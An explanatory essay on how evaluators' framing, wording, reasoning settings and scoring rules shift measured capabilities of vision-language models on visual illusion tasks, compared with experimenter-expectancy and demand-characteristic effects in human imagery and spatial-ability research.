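# How evaluators' framing changes measured AI capabilities, especially in spatial and perceptual tasks

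## How a capability score is produced

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of problems, marks its answers and publishes a score. Buyers use these scores to compare systems, and governments use them to judge risks such as misuse in cyberattacks. Much of this testing runs automatically on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems, or "items", with a rule for marking the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, describes such tests as a common measurement instrument, especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

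In a benchmark test, the framing is everything the evaluator supplies besides the problem itself: the wording of the question, the instructions, any stated expectations or stakes, the layout, and the answer format. Changing the framing can raise or lower a score even when the system and the problem stay the same, so anyone reading the score has to work out how much of it is due to the system.

### One item, from drawing to number

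The Müller-Lyer figure, a nineteenth-century visual illusion, is a convenient example to follow. It has two lines of equal length with arrowheads at their ends. The heads point outward on one line, as on an ordinary double-headed arrow, and inward on the other, so that the fins spread away from the line. Most people see the line with the spreading fins as longer, even after measuring both.

The system under test is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into the form the text decoder uses for words, and the decoder writes the answer from the picture and the question together. The prompt is the text the evaluator sends with the picture.

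In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, on this figure and 24 other illusions. The study documents every choice made in getting from the drawing to the score.

The first step is to make the images. A figure copied from a textbook would be a poor test because it was probably in the model's training data, along with its explanation. Watanabe's program therefore drew new figures with varied colours, line widths, sizes and positions. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version, and a control image, which is a matched picture without the feature that causes the illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, that feature is the fins, and the reversed version uses them to make the other line look longer. In half of the Müller-Lyer control images, one line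 really is 10% longer.

The evaluator then words the question. "Same" is clearly the right answer to "Which line is actually longer?" but not to the nearly identical "Which line looks longer?" When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, illusion answers almost disappeared across the 25 figures, but they returned when the question was about appearance. With the physical question, Sonnet gave illusion answers in under 1% of calls, and Haiku in 3% or 13%, depending on whether it reasoned first.

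The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, comes before the question. Watanabe's was one sentence: "Answer with exactly one word from the options given". This makes answers easy to mark, but it also stops the model from replying that one line looks longer although the two are equal, which is arguably the best reply to either question.

The evaluator also sets the reasoning effort, which is the amount of intermediate text a model may, or must, produce before it answers. Watanabe ran both models at their lowest thinking setting and again with thinking allowed at high effort. When asked which line looked longer, Haiku chose the one favoured by the fins in 47% of the answers that named a line without thinking, and in 84% with thinking allowed. The first figure is no better than chance, since a model that always said "top" would agree with the illusion half the time because the reversed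 images swap the sides. Sonnet chose the favoured line every time under both settings. When allowed to think, Haiku did so in 99% of calls and Sonnet in only 31%. Neither model had any tools. With a program for measuring pixels, either could probably have answered the physical question without comparing the lines by eye, so the item would have tested a different ability.

For this figure, Watanabe offered the answers "top", "bottom" and "same". In an earlier test, described in *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) asked whether the blue or the red line was longer, without offering "same" as an answer. Listing options may also raise a model's score. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that multiple choice could produce a large apparent improvement in a block-counting task even with the image removed.

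A scoring rule converts each reply into a mark. Watanabe's program checked the last word of each reply and found it invalid in 481 of 460,800 cases, which were counted as neither correct answers nor illusion answers. The rule also defines "correct", and evaluators define it differently. Ullman judged that replies about illusions could not be sorted into accurate and inaccurate, so he gave a point for human-like replies, which had to name the line that people see as longer or mention the illusion. A reply that says only "they are the same length" gets no point under that rule, but would get full marks under one that scores physical accuracy.

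Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Watanabe asked each question 16 times, which requires a rule for combining the answers into one score. Suppose a model answers "same" 4 times and "top" 12 times, and "same" is correct. Averaging gives a score of 25%, counting only the majority answer gives 0%, and pass@16, which requires just one correct answer in 16 attempts, gives 100%.

The evaluator then combines the results on individual items into a summary score, usually accuracy, which is the share of a benchmark's items that the system gets right. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, points out that evaluators may use accuracy to measure how well the system does on these particular items or to estimate how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the evaluator could have picked other items.

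Most readers see only a sentence in a report. Watanabe's data on Sonnet could support the claim that the model is subject to visual illusions, or the claim that it judges illusion figures correctly. Each claim would be based on thousands of answers, but either could mislead readers unless it states the question the model was asked.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls most of these choices the "evaluation protocol". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators always hold the scoring constant when they compare models, but not that they always hold prompts and effort constant. A prompt that suits a model badly is little use for learning what the model can do. Elicitation is the work of finding conditions that reveal what a model can do.

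### Competence and performance

Elicitation assumes that a system may be able to do more than it does on a given test. In linguistics, this idea goes back to Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

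Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI by drawing on developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they look at it longer than at one resting on a surface. The babies expect unsupported objects to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation. The psychologists detected it by measuring looking time, which doesn't depend on that control.

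Machines work under constraints too, and Firestone's main example is the answer format. Image classifiers of the 2010s had to pick a label from a fixed list. One of them labeled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, and researchers took such errors as proof that machine vision was very different from human vision. Zhou and Firestone then had people label the same patterns from the same kind of list. People picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict, so some of the strangeness of the machine's answers had come from the list.

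Firestone argues that different behaviour is therefore weak evidence of different competence until the tester has accounted for the constraints. The tester can give the machine human limits, for instance by passing its images through a model of the retina, or give people the machine's limits, as with the labels. Where neither makes sense, the tester can adapt the task to each party, much as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

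Firestone argues that this reasoning cannot excuse every failure, because the alternative explanations eventually run out. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, and Nim still did not acquire its grammar. Firestone describes a comparable case in machine vision. Nine convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor acuity did not explain the failure, and neither did the labels, since people had the same two. This is persuasive evidence that those networks lacked the ability, although Firestone accepts that a better test could overturn that conclusion.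 The conclusion does not carry over to the vision-language models of 2026.

van Duijn and colleagues apply the distinction to language models, where the prompt format or a limit on the output can hide an ability. They add that comparisons with people are often uneven, because human participants get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

A chart-reading experiment shows that a vision-language model can fail a question despite passing separate tests of the skills it requires. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested questions such as the sum of two values in a chart in three ways. The model had to read the two values off the image, work out the answer from the correct values without the image, or answer the original question directly. InternVL3.5, a small open model, read the values correctly on 90.3% of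 questions and solved 97.6% from the given values, but answered only 66.6% directly. In about three quarters of its direct errors, it had passed both of the other tests on the same question. Across the models and datasets, that share ranged from 17.7% to 75.6%. However, passing the reading test shows only that the model can extract the values when told to, and leaves open whether it had extracted them while answering directly.

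Models can succeed on a spatial test without the ability it is meant to measure, and removing the images can reveal this. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) tested two leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on questions about the layout of scenes they were not shown. Without the images, the two models averaged 53.8%, which was 16.4 percentage points above chance. Models that had the images averaged 58.8%. General knowledge of how the world is arranged was enough for most of that score, but a reader who saw only the 58.8% might well have attributed it to visual ability.

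The paper calls the gap between the two scores "5%", but 58.8% minus 53.8% is 5 percentage points. The models without images scored about 8.5% lower, because 5 is about 8.5% of 58.8. Confusing percentage points with percentages matters more when scores are small. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% is only 2 percentage points, but it doubles the score.

For AI systems, the corresponding terms are capacity and elicited performance. Capacity is what a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not a given test reveals it (philosophers disagree about what "can" requires here). Elicited performance is the score the model gets under one stated framing, with stated tools and effort. Evaluators observe only elicited performance and infer capacity from it.

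### Registering, reporting and scoring

When a new framing changes a score, it may have changed what the model registers from the picture, what the model reports, or how the evaluator scores the report. These call for different remedies, and evaluators cannot distinguish them from the score alone.

An instruction might change the model's internal record of the two lines' lengths. Psychologists call a process penetrable if it changes with what the subject is told, believes or wants, in a way that follows from the content of those beliefs. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a standard example of human vision not being penetrable, because the lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Alternatively, the instruction might leave the model's record unchanged and only affect which word it picks. People sometimes change their answers in this way when an experiment contains demand characteristics,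 which are cues about the expected result. Watanabe's models answered differently about how a figure looked and what was physically there. Watanabe notes that this resembles the human illusion, but says the models may equally have learnt how people describe such figures.

Researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether an error occurred because the model never encoded the visual evidence or because it encoded the evidence and failed to use it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) does this by translating the internal representations at each layer of the language part into words and checking whether the relevant object or attribute is among the high-ranking words. Since this probe can miss things, the paper gives upper and lower bounds on how common each kind of error is.

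The scoring rule can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. For example, Ullman's rule and a rule based on physical truth give opposite marks to the same reply, "same length."

### Why spatial and perceptual tasks

In many fields, evaluators cannot be sure of the right answer, or cannot recognise it in unfamiliar wording. Written explanations need a judge, often another language model, and NAAIMES advises checking such judges against human marking. Evaluators do not need a judge for the length of a line, because they can measure it with a ruler. If a program draws the line, they know its length in pixels before testing any model.

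Drawings can also be paired with matched controls. On the control images of the Müller-Lyer figure, Watanabe's models answered "same" when the lines were equal and picked the longer one when they differed by 10%, in nearly every call. An inability to compare two lines therefore does not explain their illusion answers on the finned versions. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of images for testing neural networks on classic psychology experiments, uses the same figure without using words. Its control images keep the fins but scatter them away from the line. A researcher trains a small decoder to read line length from the network's internal activity on these images, then applies it to the intact figures. If the decoder overestimates lines with outward fins and underestimates lines with inward ones, the illusion is present in the network's internal activity, whatever the network might have reported.

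You can measure which line is longer with a ruler, but not which line looks longer. The standard for how lines look has to come from people. Watanabe tested no people and instead took the expected direction of each illusion from the published literature on human vision.

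## Experimenter expectations in human tests of imagery and spatial ability

Mental images, the pictures people form in their heads, are also impossible to measure directly. Researchers rely on what subjects report or how quickly they press a button, and both can change with what the experimenter expects to find.

### Demand characteristics and expectancy effects

People who volunteer for an experiment will do almost anything the experimenter asks. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes a search for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse it. Each volunteer got about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions per sheet, and was told to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Volunteers also carried on for hours when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at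 least 32 pieces and start the next. Afterwards, they said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, so they illustrate compliance but do not measure it.

Compliance distorts results when volunteers can guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Orne introduced the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that help them guess, such as campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the procedure. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment will realise that the experimenter expects a change. In an earlier study by Orne, an effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis.

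The cues do not always push results towards the hypothesis. Orne suspected that they work best when they are not obvious, because people who see plainly what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest. Orne also thought that no experiment could be free of them, and that researchers should study their effect instead of trying to remove them. The simplest way to do this is to ask subjects afterwards what they thought the experiment was about. But a subject who guessed correctly spoils the data, so neither the subject nor the experimenter has much reason to pursue the question.

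The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied how experimenters' expectations affect their results. In an early experiment, a dozen students taught rats to run a maze. Half believed their rats came from a "maze-bright" strain and half that theirs were "maze-dull", although Rosenthal had assigned the rats at random. The supposedly bright rats learnt better. Because rats cannot guess a hypothesis or try to please a scientist, the students had presumably handled them differently. *Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) defines an expectancy effect as experimenters' tendency to get the results they expect because they have helped to shape the subjects' responses.

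Rosenthal and Rubin combined 345 experiments on expectancy effects from eight areas of research. Harris and Rosenthal report in *Human Performance Research* that the average effect was equivalent to a correlation of .33. An effect of this size can make a large practical difference. If half of all subjects succeed at a task, it corresponds to a success rate of 66.5% when the experimenter expects success and 33.5% when the experimenter does not.

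The correlation varied widely between types of study. It was only .08 for reaction times, the usual measure in imagery experiments, but .46 for psychophysical judgments, in which people judge physical properties such as size or loudness. Publication bias probably inflated the overall average. In doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to go unreported when they find nothing, the median effect was 0.38 standard deviations, still large enough to matter, compared with 0.82 in other reports.

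Harris and Rosenthal stress that expectancy is a systematic bias. It can lead researchers to a completely wrong conclusion, whereas random noise makes a real effect harder to find. Testing more people reduces the noise but does not remove the bias if the same experimenters test them in the same way.

### Intons-Peterson's three imagery tasks

In a well-known 1978 experiment, Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser had people memorise a map of an island with seven landmarks. On each trial, the subjects pictured the whole map and focused on one landmark. They then heard the name of another, scanned across the image to it, and pressed a button when they got there. Scanning time rose linearly with distance on the map, and Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that mental images preserve distances. However, only the subjects knew when they had reached the landmark, so the measured times depended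 on their judgement.

In 1983, Margaret Intons-Peterson tested whether experimenters' expectations could affect results on imagery tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* describes the study in detail. Intons-Peterson used three tasks from published research: scanning a mental map, rotating a mental image, and a task meant to measure the "visual angle of the mind's eye", or how wide a view a mental image gives. Every subject did two versions of each task, one using imagery and one with the figures in view.

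Intons-Peterson had assistants run the sessions. She told half of them to expect better performance with imagery and half to expect better performance with the figures in view, and each group heard a plausible reason for its expectation. The assistants were told not to reveal their expectations, and they all read the instructions aloud from the same script. On all three tasks, subjects still did better in whichever version their assistant expected them to.

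Videotapes of the sessions showed that the assistants had read the instructions more slowly and clearly for the version they favoured, apparently without intending to. This may explain the difference in scores, because it could have helped people understand the task or hinted at where they should try harder. Either way, the scores changed although nobody's ability had. The tapes alone cannot prove that the reading caused the difference, but they show that assistants can frame a task differently while reading the same script.

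The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that demand characteristics are less of a threat when subjects cannot produce the result just by wanting to. Wanting to please the experimenter does not improve a subject's memory. This protects a memory test from subjects who merely give the answer they think the experimenter wants, but less so from an experimenter who explains one condition better than another.

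### When does a belief change the process?

Intons-Peterson's experiment was about how well people performed. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had already raised a different objection to the map experiment, that the subjects might not have scanned anything. People know that longer distances take longer to cross, so subjects trying to imitate what they would do with a real map could wait for a suitable time before pressing the button, perhaps without realising it. The task itself prompts this imitation, so the "tacit knowledge" explanation does not need the experimenter to expect anything, as Borst, Kosslyn and Denis point out in *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms*.

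To decide such cases, Pylyshyn asks whether the process is penetrable, meaning that it changes in a way that follows logically from what the person believes or wants. *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999) gives the example of working out the cause of a noise outside your window. If you learn that there is a fireworks display tonight, you will interpret a bang differently, and the new interpretation follows from what you learnt. A change in how strongly the eye's feature detectors respond does not count as penetration, even if the person caused it by paying attention, because it has no logical connection to the content of a belief.

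*Imagery, Mental* (Rollins, 2005) describes an argument that mental scanning and rotation are not fixed mechanisms of the mind. If they were, they would work the same way whatever a person knew, but knowledge and belief influence imagery. One piece of evidence came from four-year-olds who saw a tilted beaker of coloured liquid and later drew it from memory. They typically drew the liquid's surface at right angles to the beaker's sides, as if the beaker were upright. Pylyshyn took this to mean that their images reflected what they understood about liquids, although the drawings might also reflect what they knew how to draw.

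A variation on the map task provides more direct evidence. According to a FutureLearn course, researchers gave people identical maps but told some that two landmarks were 20 miles apart and others that they were 80 miles apart. Response times rose with the stated distance. Both groups had learnt the same map, so the difference must have come from what they believed about the distance.

Kosslyn accepted that imagery is penetrable but did not accept that this ruled out scanning. As Rollins explains Kosslyn's reply, a person might scan faster on one task than on another while using the same basic operation, and scanning time would still rise steadily with distance whenever they used it. *Format of Children's Mental Images* separately argues that knowledge also guides ordinary seeing, so its influence on imagery cannot show that images are unlike pictures. The paper cites visual illusions as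 evidence that knowledge guides seeing, but the Müller-Lyer illusion is poor support because it persists even when people know the lines are equal.

In the 1999 paper, Pylyshyn argued that ordinary seeing does contain an impenetrable part, whose computation beliefs cannot change. He called it early vision, and held that it works out the three-dimensional shapes of surfaces from the light reaching the eyes. In his account, beliefs can still affect what a person sees by directing attention before early vision operates, or by influencing how the person identifies and judges its output. Early vision may also use one part of a picture to interpret another, because that influence stays within vision.

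Pylyshyn was arguing against a tradition that began with the psychologist Jerome Bruner in 1947 and inspired about 300 experiments in the following decade. In one of them, people saw a broken "B" that could also be read as "13". They reported a number more often when the context had led them to expect numbers. Bruner took such results as evidence that expectation affects perception itself. On Pylyshyn's account, people could see the same broken shape in either context and only identify it differently.

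Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objected that early vision is at best one component of perception. Even if Pylyshyn was right that beliefs don't affect early vision, they might still affect what people see through the other components. Much of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the line between perception and judgment.

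Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, went through the newer evidence and concluded that none of hundreds of studies made a compelling case for beliefs or desires changing what people see. They traced the failures to six pitfalls:

- Researchers look only for results that would confirm the effect, and do not check that it disappears where it should. Suppose that holding a wide rod made doorways look narrower. If people reported a doorway's width by adjusting a second doorway, that one should look narrower too, and the two errors should cancel out. An effect that remains cannot be a change in how doorways look.
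- The measure mixes what people see with what they conclude from it.
- People guess what the experimenter wants, or favour one response for some other reason.
- The pictures in the two conditions differ in simple features such as brightness.
- The manipulation changes where people direct their attention.
- It changes what people remember or recognise, after they have seen the picture normally.

Collier and Lawson (2017) re-examined an earlier experiment's apparent finding that people's ability to act on objects altered how large the objects looked to them. They found that demand characteristics from the task's context could explain the result without any change in perceived size, even if participants had not guessed the hypothesis.

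Detection tasks offer a way to separate some of these possibilities. In such a task, a person says whether a faint pattern is present, and sometimes it is not. The researcher counts hits, which are correct reports of a pattern, and false alarms, which are reports of a pattern that was not there. Together they yield two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person can tell the two cases apart. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person requires before answering "present". With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the conversion of a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve,

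d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

In an experiment in *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021), people were more willing to report a pattern when they expected it to be present (average criterion 0.246) than when they expected it to be absent (0.602). Their sensitivity did not change significantly (p = 0.719). If sensitivity were 1.5 in both conditions, expecting a pattern would raise the hit rate from about 56% to 69% and the false-alarm rate from about 9% to 16%. Someone who looked only at the hit rate might wrongly conclude that expectation had improved people's ability to see the pattern.

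A shift in criterion does not prove that perception stayed the same. The fins of the Müller-Lyer figure make a line look longer, whether it is 10 or 11 centimetres long. A person could therefore answer "long" more often and still tell the two lengths apart as well as before. The measures would then show a change of criterion, even though the fins changed how the lines looked.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem with indirect measures that subjects are unlikely to fake. In the rubber hand illusion, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hand, out of sight, receives the same strokes. Many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. In the control condition, the strokes are out of time. Besides asking people what they feel, researchers measure how far the felt position of the real hand drifts and how much the skin responds. Drawing on two preregistered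 studies of what people expect to happen, *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* (2021) argues that expectations differ between the two conditions and can confound even these measures. Following Orne, the paper acknowledges that such studies can show that a control is inadequate but not that expectation caused the effect.

### Level against shape

Jolicoeur and Kosslyn (1985), in *Is time to scan visual images due to demand characteristics?*, used Intons-Peterson's data to defend the map experiment. The assistants' expectations had made performance better or worse overall, but response times still rose linearly with distance, whichever version the assistant favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same is true of mental rotation, where response times rise with the angle people have to turn the figure.

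The distinction between the level of a set of scores and their shape is useful well beyond imagery. Suppose that scanning a mental map takes 1 second plus 0.1 seconds for each centimetre. The 1 second is the intercept, and covers whatever takes the same time at every distance, such as hearing the name and pressing the button. The 0.1 is the slope, and reflects the scanning itself. A new framing might raise the intercept or the slope, as in these invented figures, where d is the distance in centimetres:

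| Distance | Original framing: 1.0 + 0.10d | Higher intercept: 1.3 + 0.10d | Steeper slope: 1.0 + 0.15d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| 6 cm | 1.6 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| 10 cm | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Average | 1.6 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |

Both changes add 0.3 seconds to the average, so an experimenter who reported only averages could not tell them apart. If the intercept rises and the slope stays the same, the framing has probably affected something other than the scanning, such as how well people understood the instructions. A steeper slope means that each extra centimetre takes more time, which suggests that the framing has affected the scanning or people's imitation of it.

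The pattern in Intons-Peterson's data is good evidence that her assistants' expectations did not create the effect of distance, but it is weaker evidence against Pylyshyn's explanation. The assistants expected one version of the task to go better than the other, and had no reason to expect anything new about distance. All the subjects knew that longer journeys take longer, so if they were imitating a scan, both groups would have produced the same slope. To test that possibility, a researcher has to change what people believe about distance, as the stated mileages did, or stop inviting them to imitate a scan.

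In 1982, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker ran an experiment that did not ask people to form or scan a mental image. As Borst and colleagues describe it, people saw a pattern of four dots, which then vanished, and an arrow appeared in an unexpected place. They had to say whether it pointed at a spot where one of the dots had been. Their response times still rose in a straight line with the distance from the arrow to the dot. People who were only given a description of a task of this kind could not predict the form of the results, which makes it less likely that participants were imitating a result they expected. According to Rollins, Pylyshyn later conceded that task demands cannot explain every reaction-time result.

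Different processes can produce the same straight line. In their first experiment, Borst and colleagues gave 16 students both the map-style task and the arrow task, using the same arrangement of dots. If both tasks relied on one process, people who scanned quickly in one should have scanned quickly in the other. But the slopes for the two tasks had no consistent relationship across the paper's three experiments. Borst and colleagues concluded that people mainly transform the image in the map-style task and mainly shift their attention in the arrow task. A straight line that persists when the framing changes is evidence of an orderly process, but it does not identify the process or show that it stayed the same.

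### Spatial tests and gender stereotypes

The evidence that stated expectations change people's spatial scores is weaker than the evidence that an experimenter's behaviour can change them. Most of the evidence on stated expectations concerns gender. Men score higher than women on average in some spatial tests, and the gap is largest in mental rotation. Researchers have asked how much of the gap comes from stereotype threat, in which the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group lowers performance.

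Tarampi, Heydari and Hegarty (2016), in *A Tale of Two Types of Perspective Taking*, tested people's ability to work out how a scene looks from another position. Some participants took tests described as measures of spatial ability, on which men have an advantage. Others took modified versions described as measures of empathy, on which women have an advantage. Men did better than women on the spatial versions, but there was no sex difference on the empathy versions. The empathy versions also had human figures in the pictures, so this first experiment changed the tests as well as their description. Two further experiments indicated that both the stereotype and the figures contributed.

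In *Do Gender-Related Stereotypes Affect Spatial Performance?* (Sanchis-Segura, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018), 105 students did three rounds of the same type of mental rotation problem. The experimenter introduced the rounds as "optimized for women", "optimized for men" and "neutral", and supported these descriptions with fake brain scans and graphs. A gap between men and women emerged only when the instructions reactivated the stereotype, and only among humanities students, not among those in science and engineering. Changes in self-confidence explained part of the pattern. However, each of the four groups had only 22 to 30 people, and the manipulation was easy to notice because the backgrounds were pink for the women's round and blue for the men's. Orne's warning about giving a test twice with something in between also applies.

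Newer studies have found no direct effect. Guérin, Saulnier and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit gender stereotypes and sexually polymorphic cognition by gender identity*, gave eight cognitive tasks to 488 adults: 160 cisgender women, 172 cisgender men and 156 transgender or nonbinary people. In two of the three conditions, the experimenter said before each task that either men or women usually did better at it. These statements did not directly affect performance. In exploratory analyses, gaps between the groups appeared under some conditions and not others, but that can happen by chance when a gap is close to the threshold of statistical significance. The study also pooled data from an earlier phase without the stereotype statements, so the comparison is less well controlled than in a single randomised experiment.

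*Gender stereotypes and the construction of self-beliefs in spatial cognition* (Arrighi and Hausmann, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 80 women and 50 men that used a subtler method. Participants filled in a questionnaire that either brought gender to mind or was neutral, then took two mental rotation tests. Men scored higher, but the questionnaire did not directly affect either sex's scores. Women who had less confidence in their spatial ability, or who believed the stereotype more strongly, tended to score lower. This correlation could arise partly because women who find such tasks hard have noticed that they do.

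Arrighi and Hausmann cite meta-analyses that put the effect of stereotype threat on women's cognitive performance at about 0.26 standard deviations and describe it as difficult to replicate. The sex difference in the most sensitive mental rotation tests is 0.56 to 0.73 standard deviations, so even at its full estimated size, the effect would be less than half of that gap.

An effect of 0.26 is also too small for most of these experiments to detect. Arrighi and Hausmann planned their sample size to detect an effect about twice as large. If their 80 women were split evenly between the two questionnaires, a true effect of 0.26 would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 230 women in each condition, more than Guérin and colleagues had in their whole sample of cisgender women. The recent null results are evidence against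 a large effect of stated stereotypes on spatial scores but are compatible with a small one.

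## How the wording of a visual question changes the answer

Changing one word in a question about a picture can change the problem. "Which line looks longer?" is about how the lines appear, while "Which line is longer?" is about their lengths in the drawing. By contrast, telling people that men are better at mental rotation leaves the rotation problem the same.

### Looking longer and being longer

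Psychologists have long studied this difference in people. In a size-matching task, a person looks at a distant object and picks the nearby object that is the same size. The experimenter can ask for the distant object's real size or its apparent size. Kavšek (2026), in *Development of size constancy in children*, describes a study in which children aged 5 to 9 underestimated the size of distant objects by similar amounts under both instructions. From the age of 10, people underestimated less when asked for the real size. Adults asked for the real size may overestimate it, according to *Developmental Trajectories of Size Constancy as Implicitly Examined by Simple Reaction Times*.

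Wording also affects how people match colours. *Color constancy in real-world settings* describes experiments in which people adjusted a patch under one light to match a patch under another. They allowed for the difference in lighting better when asked to make the patches look as if they were "made from the same paper" than when asked to make them look the same.

These people were answering two questions, one about how the figure looks and one about its actual size, and a vision-language model that gives two answers may be doing the same. For the Müller-Lyer figure, "the top line looks longer" and "the lines are the same length" can both be right, so a model that gives both answers isn't necessarily making an error. A useful model should be able to give both. If a user mentions "the larger red circle" in a picture where two red circles are the same size, the model can only work out which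 one the user means if it knows which one looks larger to people.

Some pictures make a question ambiguous even when it avoids the word "looks". *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi et al., 2025) gives the example of a road scene in which several cars take up equal areas of the picture. A model asked which car is largest could say that they are all the same size, which is true of the picture, or choose the farthest car, which would have to be larger in a real scene to fill the same area. An earlier benchmark accepted only the first answer.

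"Looks" is ambiguous in another way when evaluators ask a model the question. It could mean what the model registers from the picture, or what people would see in it. A model trained on descriptions of the Müller-Lyer illusion can answer in the second sense by recognising the figure, without comparing the lines.

### Illusions where there are none

An evaluator can test whether a model is relying on recognition by altering a famous illusion so that the familiar answer becomes false. In 2024, Ullman tested eight models using ten illusions altered in this way. In the altered Müller-Lyer figure, one line really is much longer than the other, and the altered duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro were the best at recognising the real illusions, but they also treated most of the altered images as illusions.

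Ullman then put the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question. With this wording, the same three models reported illusions in all or nearly all of the altered images and did worse on plain control images. The other five models changed little, but their answers were already poor. Since the added phrase was false for the altered images, the three leading models may have relied on the evaluator's statement more than on the picture. The test was small, with one person scoring the replies and no human participants.

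Shinozaki and colleagues ran a more controlled version, testing four models on 14 illusions with fixed lists of answers. They also showed a sample of the images to 52 people. Each image came with one question about its actual features and another about its apparent features. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small circles looks larger than the one surrounded by large circles. In the altered version, that circle really is larger.

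On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the images and Claude 3.5 for 61%. The most common human answers were right on both questions for 62.5%, so the models seemed to understand the illusions about as well as people. Shinozaki and colleagues then looked at altered versions of the images each model had got right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14% of these and Claude 3.5 for none, while the human answers were right for all of them. In most of their errors, the models gave the textbook answer to the genuine illusion, that one circle looked larger but the two were really the same size.

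Recognising a famous figure cannot explain all of these errors. Claude 3.5 made the same mistake on 88% of the matching control images, which had no surrounding circles. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to call two shapes the same. Such a model will do well on genuine illusions, where "same" is correct, whether or not it has compared the shapes.

### Eight wordings of one question

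Watanabe, whose study came out in November 2026, asked about every image in eight ways. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the wordings were:

- **False fact:** the prompt states that one line is slightly longer, always choosing the one that the fins make look shorter, and asks which line looks longer "even so".
- **Neutral:** "Which line looks longer?"
- **Warning:** the prompt warns the model not to be fooled by appearances.
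- **Physical fact:** "Which line is actually longer?"
- **Illusion:** the prompt says that the figure is an illusion.
- **Kind:** it says that this is an illusion of length.
- **Name:** it names the illusion.
- **Truth:** "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?"

One of these questions asks about the physical fact, and the rest ask how the picture looks. Each had three paraphrases, and Watanabe asked both Claude models all of them about each of the 300 images.

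| Model and setting | Illusion answers to the physical question | Illusion answers after the truth | D, neutral question | D, after the truth | Illusions with an effect after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

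When asked about appearance, the models usually gave the illusion answer, even if the prompt had just stated the truth. Telling them that the figure was an illusion, or giving its kind or name, did not reduce these answers either. The warning about appearances did, especially with thinking on, but a model might reasonably interpret it as a request for the physical fact.

The high percentages after the truth partly reflect the wording. "Even so, which line looks longer?" suggests that one of them does, so it encourages the model to name a line instead of answering "same". Watanabe therefore also calculated a direction measure, D. For illusions where the model chooses between two sides, D is the share of side-naming answers that pick the side favoured by the illusion:

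D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers).

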